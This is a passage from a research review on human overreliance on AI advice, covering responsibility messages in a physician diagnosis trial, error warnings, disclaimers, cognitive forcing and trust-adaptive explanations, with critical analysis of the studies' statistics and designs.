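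Physicians who saw the disagreement cue agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than those in the control group. The groups' first diagnoses did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the benefit probably came after the physicians saw the advice. If physicians who revised a diagnosis always adopted the AI's, then

final accuracy − first accuracy = (wrong diagnoses corrected − right diagnoses abandoned) ÷ all cases

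A message that reduces overreliance should lower the number of right diagnoses that physicians abandon. Liu and Wu do not report this number, the number of wrong diagnoses corrected, how accurate the AI was on the ten cases, or how often physicians accepted its wrong diagnoses. Researchers can look for both the help and the harm from AI advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a simulation with virtual patients, designed to measure physicians' accuracy and the risk that they submit a diagnosis matching a wrong AI suggestion.

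The AI was probably right in most of Liu and Wu's cases. *Performance stability despite iteration* reports that ChatGPT-5.2 correctly answered 89.3% of 600 questions on the 2025 licensing exam, including 95.0% of the easier questions and 81.8% of the harder ones. At these rates, it would be right on about 88% of a set with five easy and five difficult cases. This estimate is rough because Liu and Wu rewrote their questions as case descriptions and had their own experts judge the difficulty.

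If the AI was wrong in one case out of ten, resisting its wrong advice could have raised accuracy by at most 0.1, and only if every physician in the control group got that case wrong and every physician with the cue got it right. The observed gain was 0.125, so at least some of it would have come from accepting correct advice. Physicians in every group would also have been more accurate if they had adopted all of the AI's diagnoses, so their main problem would have been underreliance.

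A prompt at the moment of disagreement is well suited to correcting underreliance on an accurate AI. Suppose that a physician's first diagnosis is right in 60% of cases, the AI is right in 88%, and their errors are independent. Then

only the AI is right: 0.40 × 0.88 = 0.352

only the physician is right: 0.60 × 0.12 = 0.072

When either the physician or the AI is right, but not both, the AI is right about five times out of six, so a prompt to reconsider will mostly reach physicians who should change their minds. If the AI were right in only half of cases, the prompt would more often reach physicians who should keep their original answer.

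Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in their used-car experiment. Participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of all trials, and the advice was right in more than two thirds of those trials.

But the equal-responsibility group's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the cue mainly corrected underreliance. Physicians in this group also agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, and their rates did not differ significantly from those of the group with the disagreement cue. If the AI was right nine times out of ten, more revision should have made them more accurate, but they were the least accurate group.

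Perhaps the AI made more mistakes on these cases than its exam results suggest. If so, the equal-responsibility group may have adopted many wrong diagnoses, while physicians with the disagreement cue revised about as often but chose better. That would be evidence that the physicians with the cue were better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, and it is the most favourable reading of the trial for anyone who wants to reduce overtrust. But chance differences in the groups' first diagnoses could also have contributed, since groups of 24 can differ by about one case in ten without a test detecting it. Liu and Wu recorded a first and a final diagnosis, so they could narrow down the explanation by publishing the ratios for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

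### Mistakes the AI and the physician share

In all four groups, a case ended as soon as the physician's diagnosis matched the AI's. If both had made the same mistake, the physician could not reconsider, and those in the disagreement-cue group saw no cue. The trial therefore provides no evidence about how to catch shared errors, which may be common where a misleading symptom leads both to the same wrong disease. A hospital could add prompts to randomly chosen cases where the two agree, but this would also interrupt physicians in many cases where nothing is wrong.

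A disagreement cue also requires the user to make a judgement before seeing the AI's. If a physician asks a language model first and adopts its diagnosis, the system has no earlier diagnosis to compare with the model's, so the users who trust an AI most may never see the message. All of Liu and Wu's physicians decided before seeing the AI's answer. Deciding first may itself reduce overreliance, so their results may not apply to systems that show the AI's answer immediately.

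### Timing, wording or attention

Liu and Wu suggest that prompting physicians when they disagree with the AI may support checking better than a statement before the task. But they also describe prompting the groups with full and equal responsibility during the cases, before physicians revised or submitted their diagnoses. Physicians could revise only when they disagreed with the AI, so these prompts must have been most relevant at the same moment as the disagreement cue. The groups may have differed less in the timing of the prompts than in their content.

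The disagreement cue told physicians to verify the information, but the other messages apparently didn't. According to the protocol, this group also saw how confident the AI was. Liu and Wu don't mention this display in their paper, and they state that responsibility allocation was the only difference between the groups.

Information about the AI's confidence could by itself have made Liu and Wu's physicians more accurate. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI's confidence agreed with it more when it was right and relied on it less when it was wrong. If the physicians accepted high-confidence advice and questioned low-confidence advice, they could have improved without feeling any more responsible.

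The cue may also have worked by making physicians pause or by drawing their attention to the disagreement. It is very unlikely to have led to extensive checking, because ISRCTN lists the whole session, including the final questionnaire, as about ten minutes. With less than a minute per case, physicians had little time to do more than reread the case and the AI's reasons.

Liu and Wu did not measure felt responsibility, and they accept that diffusion of responsibility is only a plausible explanation for their results. Their questionnaire results hint that the cue worked in some other way. Physicians who saw it reported less mental effort than those in the control and full-responsibility groups, and were less inclined to take all the credit for the diagnoses. If the cue had made them feel more responsible and therefore check harder, they would probably have reported more effort. But credit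 for a good diagnosis is different from responsibility for a bad one, so this evidence is indirect.

Research on honesty also suggests caution about assuming that the timing of a personal statement matters. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more honestly when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect in six experiments with almost 5,800 people. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

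### The missing control group

To find out whether responsibility matters, researchers would need a control group that sees a neutral prompt at the same moment as the disagreement cue. The prompt could read, "Your diagnosis differs from the AI's. Please confirm your final diagnosis." It should match the responsibility message in length and time on screen. If both prompts helped equally, the benefit would come from the interruption or the reminder of the disagreement.

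The instruction to verify needs separate treatment. A small set of groups would be enough:

| Group | Prompt when the diagnoses differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Neutral request to confirm the diagnosis |
| 3 | Instruction to verify |
| 4 | Statement that the physician is responsible |
| 5 | Instruction to verify and statement of responsibility |

Either every group or no group should see the AI's confidence. Comparing groups 2 and 4 would isolate the effect of the statement of responsibility, and comparing groups 3 and 5 would show whether the statement adds anything to an instruction to verify. To test timing, researchers could have a sixth group read group 4's statement before the first case and see the neutral prompt when the diagnoses differ.

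The researchers should also measure how responsible the physicians feel. After the task, the physicians could divide responsibility between themselves and the AI on a slider like the one Nyilasy and colleagues used. Asking them before each final diagnosis would be risky, because the question could remind the control group of their responsibility.

The AI would have to be wrong often enough for researchers to count how many correct diagnoses physicians abandon. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* describes an efficient way to get such data. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI always recommended the one they had not chosen. Every question therefore produced a disagreement, and every change of answer either corrected a mistake or caused one. But the AI was right exactly when the participant was wrong, so the method cannot show how people respond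 to an AI whose accuracy does not depend on theirs. For a test of responsibility messages, researchers would do better to fix the AI's diagnoses in advance, half of them right and half wrong.

### How reliable is the result?

A comparison between two groups of 24 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.81 standard deviations, by the power formula given earlier. The disagreement cue improved accuracy by about 0.89 standard deviations. When a small experiment finds a significant effect, chance has often made that effect look larger than it is, so the true benefit is probably smaller. An experiment would need about 80 physicians per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit half as large.

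A strict correction for the six comparisons of accuracy would lower the significance threshold to about P = 0.008. The difference between the disagreement-cue and control groups would still be significant, but the difference between full and equal responsibility (P = 0.047) would not. So there is only weak evidence that telling physicians they are solely responsible is better than telling them they share responsibility with the AI.

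Physicians also knew which responsibility message they had received, as Liu and Wu acknowledge. Those told to verify may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to reconsider. This is hard to avoid when the treatment is a message, but a neutral prompt would reduce the problem by giving both groups a similar hint.

Liu and Wu report four groups of exactly 24 people, but they describe simple randomisation, which assigns each person independently. That procedure would divide 96 people this evenly only about once in 900 attempts. The platform may have kept recruiting until each group had 24 usable participants, which could be harmless, but Liu and Wu describe no such rule.

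Liu and Wu registered the trial with ISRCTN in June 2026, almost five months after recruitment ended. They state that they had preregistered their outcomes and analyses on another platform, AsPredicted, before collecting data, but in their protocol they wrote that they did so "before formal analysis". ISRCTN also lists the first enrolment on 1 December 2025, before ethics approval on 27 December. The dates may be approximate, but they leave some doubt about what the researchers had decided before they saw any data. The journal's editor considered the risk of bias low and granted an exception to the journal's registration rules, but advised readers to assess claims about the outcomes carefully.

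A brief search found no replication, and no other experiment that varied how a message divides responsibility between users and an AI system.

### Repeated messages

Each physician saw at most ten prompts in one short session. Liu and Wu warn that the effect could fade through *alert fatigue*, in which people stop responding to alerts because they see so many. Research on other kinds of messages suggests this is a serious risk.

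*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit, and they were also less likely to accept one when more of the reminders were repeats. Yet the researchers found no evidence that clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert declined over time. The number of alerts clinicians receive during a visit may therefore matter more than how long an alert has been in use.

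*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) did find that people became much less likely to heed warnings about the permissions mobile apps requested during a three-week field experiment. The decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance changed. In a five-day laboratory experiment, attention to security warnings also fell with repetition but partly recovered overnight.

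*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered reasoning and estimation questions with AI advice. For some of them, a disclaimer about relying on the advice stayed on the screen throughout. The disclaimer reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

A disagreement cue appears less often than a message shown in every case, but how much less depends on the user and the AI. At least 42% of cases would trigger the cue for the physician and AI in the earlier example. If the physician were right in 90% of cases and the AI in 95%, about 14% would trigger it, again assuming independent errors. Experts would see the cue less often and might keep paying attention to it for longer. But they might also notice that the AI is usually right when they disagree, and start to treat the cue as a signal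 to accept the AI's answer.

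## Do warnings about AI errors work better than messages about responsibility?

Error warnings may work better than responsibility messages, but the evidence is weak. In the one experiment that compared them directly, an error warning made people check more on some measures, while a responsibility notice had no detectable effect. Neither message detectably improved their decisions. In other experiments, warnings reduced overreliance in some settings and made no clear difference in others.

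### The direct comparison

In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on choosing job applicants, a group of 33 people read an error warning instead of the responsibility notice. The warning said that software had extracted information from the applications and compared it with the job requirements. It added that such systems might make errors, so it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding.

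The table compares this group with the 28 people who read neither message. Asterisks mark the statistically significant differences.

| | First job, no message | First job, warning | Second job, no message | Second job, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds on profiles | 234 | 121 | 285 | 244 |
| Seconds on detail pages | 48 | 74 | 44 | 61 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts | 27 | 36 | 15 | 32* |
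| Detail pages opened | 8.32 | 15.18* | 8.43 | 14.76 |
| Transcripts opened | 1.43 | 2.76 | 1.21 | 2.33* |
| Suitable applicants chosen, of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.46 | 4.39 |

For the first job, people who had read the warning opened nearly twice as many detail pages. For the second, the only significant increases were in their use of the chatbot transcripts, where they could not have found the planted errors. They also spent less time on the main profile pages, although Kupfer and colleagues describe a tendency towards more checking on every measure. The 121-second figure is so low that it may be a misprint.

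Kupfer and colleagues compared each message with the control group but not with the other message, so their results do not establish that the warning worked better. The responsibility group opened an average of 10.47 detail pages for the first job, 4.71 fewer than the warned group. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about half a page more in the responsibility group to ten pages more in the warned group. The result for the second job is almost the same. The warning probably encouraged more checking, but chance could explain the difference.

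The extra checking may have helped a little. The correlation reported earlier predicts that seven more detail pages would lead to nearly 0.3 more suitable applicants for the first job, and the warned group achieved that gain. But the margin of error was about 0.4, so the experiment could not distinguish a gain that small from chance. For the second job, the warned group did slightly worse than the control group.

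People who had read the warning rated the quality of their decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 in the control group. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked how thoroughly they had considered the information, so the higher rating partly reflects the checking itself.

Both messages told people to verify the dashboard's ratings. The warning gave a practical reason, that the ratings might be wrong, while the responsibility notice gave a legal one. A practical reason may be more persuasive to someone who wants to choose well and does not expect to be taken to court. But the warning also described how the software worked, which may have helped people guess what it could get wrong.

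### Warnings about an AI with a consistent error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on a task that people could do well by themselves. Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy, according to whether most cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, most participants saw an AI's recommendation above the picture. The recommendation was wrong for 10 samples, all with the same proportion of dark to light cells. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had adopted its error.

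In the first experiment, each of 175 students was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | People | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
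|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 78 | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy, but their "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The only significant difference between groups was on the last five of the ten samples that the AI got wrong, where people told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people told nothing. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people followed an AI less after learning its accuracy, however the researchers expressed it. The wording may matter, but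 the evidence for giving people a figure at all is stronger.

The warning does not seem to have worked by correcting people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Students who had received no figure estimated that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet they followed its wrong recommendations most often. People may know roughly how often an AI makes mistakes but fail to apply this to the case in front of them, in which case a warning acts more as a reminder.

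The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third the difference while the AI was on was only three percentage points and not significant. Both experiments used the same warning, so we can combine their results, weighting each by its precision. This gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 16. The warning probably helps on this task, though less than the second experiment alone suggests. In both experiments the comparison group, like the warned group, read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a warning to a favourable description.

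After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning made more errors than people who had never used it, while people who had read the warning did not differ significantly from those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens this evidence. In the first two experiments, the messages also made no significant difference to how people classified evenly split samples, which had no right answer but could be classified by following the AI's earlier pattern.

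Even with the warning, people who had the AI misclassified 32% of the samples that it got wrong, compared with 4% for people without the AI. The AI did help on samples with the opposite mix of colours, where its advice was right. People with it misclassified 3% to 5% of these, and people without it 13%. Across all 60 samples, though, no warning brought the error rate with the AI (about 6%) down to the rate without it (about 3%).

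The messages did not noticeably lead people to reject correct advice, so they did more than make people reluctant to follow the AI. But participants could judge most of the samples at a glance and would have answered correctly even if they had ignored the AI. A warning could do more harm on a harder task, where people need the advice.

### A disclaimer, marked words and an unstated answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), the 400-person experiment with a standing disclaimer mentioned earlier, used harder tasks. Each participant answered two logic questions from the admission test for American law schools and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose advice that was wrong about half the time.

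One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with one of three changes:

- A disclaimer reminded them to verify the information, because the AI might not know their full context.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words that the model had been uncertain about when generating the text.
- The advice made a case for an answer without stating it, so that participants had to work the answer out.

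The table shows results for the logic questions, counting only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last two columns give the measures of discrimination and reluctance explained earlier, calculated from the pooled rates.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
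| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

All three changes lowered the share of wrong advice that people followed. Highlighting also made people follow much less of the right advice, so most of its effect was to make them more reluctant to follow any advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two rates. It also improved people's confidence in one respect, since their confidence rose less when they followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice.

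The evidence that the disclaimer worked is weak. The result for the ratio (p = 0.04) is one of 36 comparisons that Bo and colleagues report for these measures. None of the 36 p-values is above 0.5, even where two groups had the same rate, which suggests that they tested for differences in only one direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value of 0.04 and make the result nonsignificant. Participants' final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars.

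It is also unclear how the disclaimer could have led to better verification. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could only reread the question and the advice. Those who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who did not. The disclaimer may have made them read more critically, or the result may be due to chance.

Leaving the answer unstated had its clearest effect on the jar estimates. Bo and colleagues removed the last step of the model's calculation, so participants had to do it themselves. The share of good advice that people followed, counting any movement towards it, fell from 91% to 67%, and the share of bad advice they followed fell from 85% to 57%. Many apparently decided that the advice was not worth the arithmetic. The change made the advice harder to use without making it much easier to judge.

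Highlighting can also increase agreement with an AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with prepared answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Different groups saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or individual words, and one group saw no uncertainty information. The group shown word-level uncertainty agreed with the model more than the group shown none. The group shown step-level uncertainty did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

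These people may have treated the display as a substitute for checking, since a step with no warning can seem to have been checked already. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models often remain confident when they are wrong. Marks based on a model's own uncertainty can therefore direct people away from its worst mistakes.

### From scepticism to a better decision

A review from June 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, helps to explain why results on warnings differ. It covers people who use AI systems to complete a task, such as finding a product or getting medical information, and separates four things that researchers often run together:

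- Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
- Attempted verification is comparing the answer with another source.
- Successful verification is finding the error.
- Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision.

People may doubt an AI's answer and not check it, check it and miss the error, or reject it without having found anything wrong. All 18 studies that the review lists examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when a warning fails, it is often impossible to tell whether users kept trusting the AI or tried to check its answer and found nothing wrong.

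According to the review, general warnings are among the easiest remedies for organisations to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. It cites *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a trial in which the standard ChatGPT notice made no significant difference to whether medical students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Spearing and co-workers ran another experiment, in which a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation still influenced them as much as before.

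Describing where an AI tends to fail looks more promising than giving a general warning. In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, described in the review, people who read such descriptions detected more of the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. With these descriptions, users know where to look for errors, whereas a general warning gives them no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

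In the tissue-sample task, the AI made all ten of its errors on the 20 samples, out of 60, that had a 60:40 or 40:60 mix of colours. Someone who knew this could have examined those 20 carefully and accepted the AI's label on the rest, catching every error with a third of the work. The general warning gave users no reason to check some samples more carefully than others. But a description of where an AI makes errors is limited by the developer's knowledge of the system, and users who rely on it may stop looking for other kinds of errors.

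Seeing a system's errors can have a similar effect to reading a description of them. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on an automated system after seeing it make mistakes during training. They suggest that companies could plant errors in a system's recommendations and point them out when users miss them. Unlike a notice, this would show users that they personally overlook mistakes. The company would have to correct every planted error before it affected a real applicant, and frequent planted errors might make people distrust an otherwise reliable system.

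### Own answers, pauses and easy checks

Designers can also change the steps a user must go through. Measures that make people think before they accept a recommendation are called *cognitive forcing*. For example, a system may make the user wait for its advice, or withhold it until the user has given their own answer.

People who answer before seeing the advice can notice when it disagrees with them, and they have already done some of the work of judging the case. But in the criminal cases described earlier, judging first made no clear difference to how often people gave in to a wrong assessment. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants always answered first, and those who saw plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers. Bo and colleagues point out that answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so people who go straight to a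 chatbot may rely on it even more.

Pauses address the temptation to accept advice because it saves time. If users have to wait anyway, they lose less time by thinking about the case. In their experiment on healthier meals, Buçinca and co-workers tested a delay along with other cognitive forcing designs, such as asking people to decide first. Together the designs reduced overreliance, but this result does not isolate the effect of waiting.

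Spending more time on advice does not necessarily lead people to use it better. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people took significantly longer when the advice had highlighted words or left the answer unstated. On the jar task, leaving the answer unstated nearly doubled the time they spent relative to their first estimate. Neither change significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed. The disclaimer added almost no time and did better on the logic questions. Delays also affect every case, including the majority in which a good AI is right.

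An explanation can make checking easier, but only if following it takes less effort than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the different explanations that Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people solving mazes. Written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. A line drawn along the AI's route did reduce overreliance on difficult mazes, and it worked better when it changed colour where it ran into a wall, so that people could see the error at once.

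Few real tasks are as easy to check as a route, which is visibly wrong if it crosses a wall. A wrong diagnosis can come with an explanation in which every sentence sounds reasonable. The 2026 review cites an experiment by Kim and co-workers in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

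Even sources may influence users partly through their reputation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in earlier work opened at least one of the listed sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on whether claims were true. They could open the evidence behind each verdict with one click on the same page, but its sources were not named. Participants most often chose this evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it was. They used it less when the AI also explained its verdict in words.

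Warren and colleagues made the evidence available to every participant, so their experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. The experiment suggests that people will look at evidence when they can reach it easily. Participants in Kupfer's experiment, mostly students, had to open an applicant's profile to find a missing qualification. A dashboard could instead show each essential requirement beside the sentence in the application that is supposed to meet it.

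### Motivation, knowledge and cost

In the simple model described earlier, a person checks an answer when the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a right answer, outweighs the effort of checking. Each remedy mainly affects one part of this decision.

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence for its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility message | Motivation: a right answer matters more | No detectable increase in checking in Kupfer's experiment |
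| General error warning | Motivation: the AI seems less likely to be right | More checking on some measures; mixed effects on overreliance |
| Description of the AI's weak points | Knowledge of where to check | Better error detection in three kinds of task |
| Marks on uncertain words or steps | Knowledge of where to check, if the marks follow the errors | More reluctance in one experiment, more agreement in another |
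| Own answer first | Cost: the user has already done part of the work | Small and uncertain effect on following wrong advice |
| Pause | Cost: accepting the advice at once saves less time | Little evidence on pauses alone |
| Evidence or explanation that is easy to check | Cost of checking | Less overreliance on difficult mazes |

The table partly explains why the two kinds of message may differ in effect. Someone who already wants to decide well gains little from hearing that the decision is hers, but she may not have considered that the software could misread a qualification. Someone who knows that the software makes mistakes but assumes a colleague will catch them learns more from a responsibility message. Most participants in experiments probably resemble the first person, because they expect the researchers to evaluate them.

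The model also suggests that the effect of one remedy can depend on another. Suppose a user believes the AI is right 90% of the time, that checking would raise this to 95%, and that a right answer is worth $1 to her. Checking is then worth 5 cents. A warning that lowers her estimate of the AI's accuracy to 85% raises the value of checking to 10 cents. A responsibility message that doubles the value she places on a right answer has the same effect. If checking costs her 15 cents of effort, neither message alone will get her to check, but both together will, because they raise its value to 20 cents. If putting the evidence beside the advice cuts the cost to 4 cents, she checks without either message.

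People do not calculate like this, and the figures are only an illustration. But if checking takes too much effort, an experiment can find that a message has no effect, even though the same words might work on a screen that makes checking easier. A company that can make checking easier should probably do so before it adds a notice. If it cannot, because a thorough check means reading a whole file, it has more reason to combine an error warning with a statement of responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues gave these messages to separate groups, so their experiment does not show whether people who read both would check more.

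## Can an AI assistant notice overtrust and respond to it in conversation?

When users keep reporting how much they trust an AI assistant, it can respond to high trust in ways that make them accept wrong advice less often. Nobody has yet shown that an assistant can reliably detect overtrust without asking.

Holbrook, Wagner and colleagues argue in *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) that, in many contexts, an AI system meant to serve people's goals and welfare will have to gauge their tendency to overtrust it and counter that tendency where necessary. They base this on their own research on grave decisions, such as the drone-strike experiments, in which people reversed most of the answers that a robot disputed at random.

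### What the assistant would have to estimate

Overtrust is a mismatch between trust and reliability, so an assistant needs an estimate of each. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for adjusting users' trust while they work, subtracts one from the other:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

If the user's estimated trust exceeds the system's estimated trustworthiness by more than a chosen threshold, the testbed classifies the user as overtrusting. It then displays a fixed warning and sends a prompt to the language model. For example, if trust is 0.9 and trustworthiness is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap of 0.2 would trigger the warning at a threshold of 0.15 but not at 0.25. Designers can set a lower threshold for riskier uses, but they will then interrupt more people whose trust is reasonable.

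Trustworthiness is hard to estimate too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the confidence AI systems state is often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It suggests studying whether figures based on a system's measured performance would serve people better. If an assistant overestimates its own reliability, it will underestimate the gap between a user's trust and its actual reliability in the cases where overtrust does the most damage.

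An assistant could estimate trust by asking users directly or watching what they do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording whether people open sources, what follow-up questions they ask, and how much they edit generated text before using it. They note that heavy reliance with little checking may signal overreliance. But someone who accepts an answer at once may already have known it.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

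In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. The rating determined what the AI showed on the next problem.

Lay participants with university degrees answered two-option school science questions, and were right 67% of the time on their own. Professional doctors diagnosed computer-generated patients from lists of symptoms, and were right 74% of the time. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, but some of the science groups used an overconfident version that was right 64% of the time. Each group had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

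Srinivasan and Thomason first checked whether participants' trust was related to how often they switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases in which the AI disagreed with their first answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the three combinations of task and AI, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. But these correlations were calculated from the average switching rate at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so a single trust rating predicts a single decision less well than they suggest.

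They then tried two kinds of explanation, which the language model GPT-4o had written in advance. When a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a *supporting explanation*, a few sentences arguing for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a *counter-explanation*, which kept the answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. For example, the AI diagnosed a hoarse seven-year-old with acute laryngitis but added that the pain around his right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

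The table shows the range of improvements over groups that never saw explanations. Each column covers only moments when trust was low or high.

| | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the targeted error | 13–31% (underreliance) | 10–23% (overreliance) |
| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in final accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

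The 38% that Srinivasan and Thomason highlight comes from people who trusted the AI too little, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for overtrust. *Total inappropriate reliance* is the sum of underreliance and overreliance. In terms of the shares of right advice (H) and wrong advice (F) that people follow, it is

(1 − H) + F = 1 − (H − F)

If people had cut both rates by the same number of percentage points, the total would not have changed. The reductions therefore suggest that people distinguished more between right and wrong advice.

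In another experiment, the AI gave each participant supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. This combination produced the highest accuracy on both tasks.

Some of the benefit may have come from extra time to think. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. In another experiment with the science questions, people with high trust had to pause for 10 seconds after seeing the advice, and this reduced overreliance even without an explanation. A 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust, but it appeared before they had any advice to consider.

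The samples were also small. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated overreliance and underreliance separately for each participant at low or high trust, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough cases to count.

### Explanations shown every time

Counter-explanations helped less when everyone saw them on every problem. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at counter-explanations that always appear, which fits the research on repeated alerts. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. The researchers suspect that people who see many explanations also see many misleading ones, and stop believing the explanations.

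However, the comparison at high trust has a weakness. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but what people saw could then change their trust. If constant counter-explanations made most people more cautious, those who still rated their trust at 9 or 10 would have been an unusually trusting minority who might have done badly under any design.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions, with 30 people in each of two groups. The system generated ten answers with reasoning and recommended the most common one. When trust was high, it also showed the reasoning behind a different answer.

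| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

By the formula above, the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. People with high trust still accepted more than two fifths of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. When all ten generated answers agreed, the system also had no opposing argument to show, so trusting users saw its most consistent mistakes without a counterargument.

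### Inferring trust without asking

In the main experiments, participants rated their trust after every problem. Giving ratings did not seem to change their behaviour much, since a group that gave them accepted 34.8% of wrong advice and a group that gave none accepted 37.2%. But few people would answer the same question after every chatbot reply.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to infer the ratings from the record of each session. One of their methods adjusted an estimate after every problem:

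new estimate = *r* × outcome + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

The outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how much the latest problem counts. If *r* is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0, one right answer raises it to 0.2, and a wrong answer then lowers it to −0.04.

The best of the five methods produced estimates that correlated with people's actual ratings at 0.51, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. None of the methods identified high trust well. The highest F1 score was 0.495. F1 combines the share of flagged moments that were actually high-trust with the share of high-trust moments that were flagged. A system would score 0.5 if half its flags were wrong and it missed half the high-trust moments.

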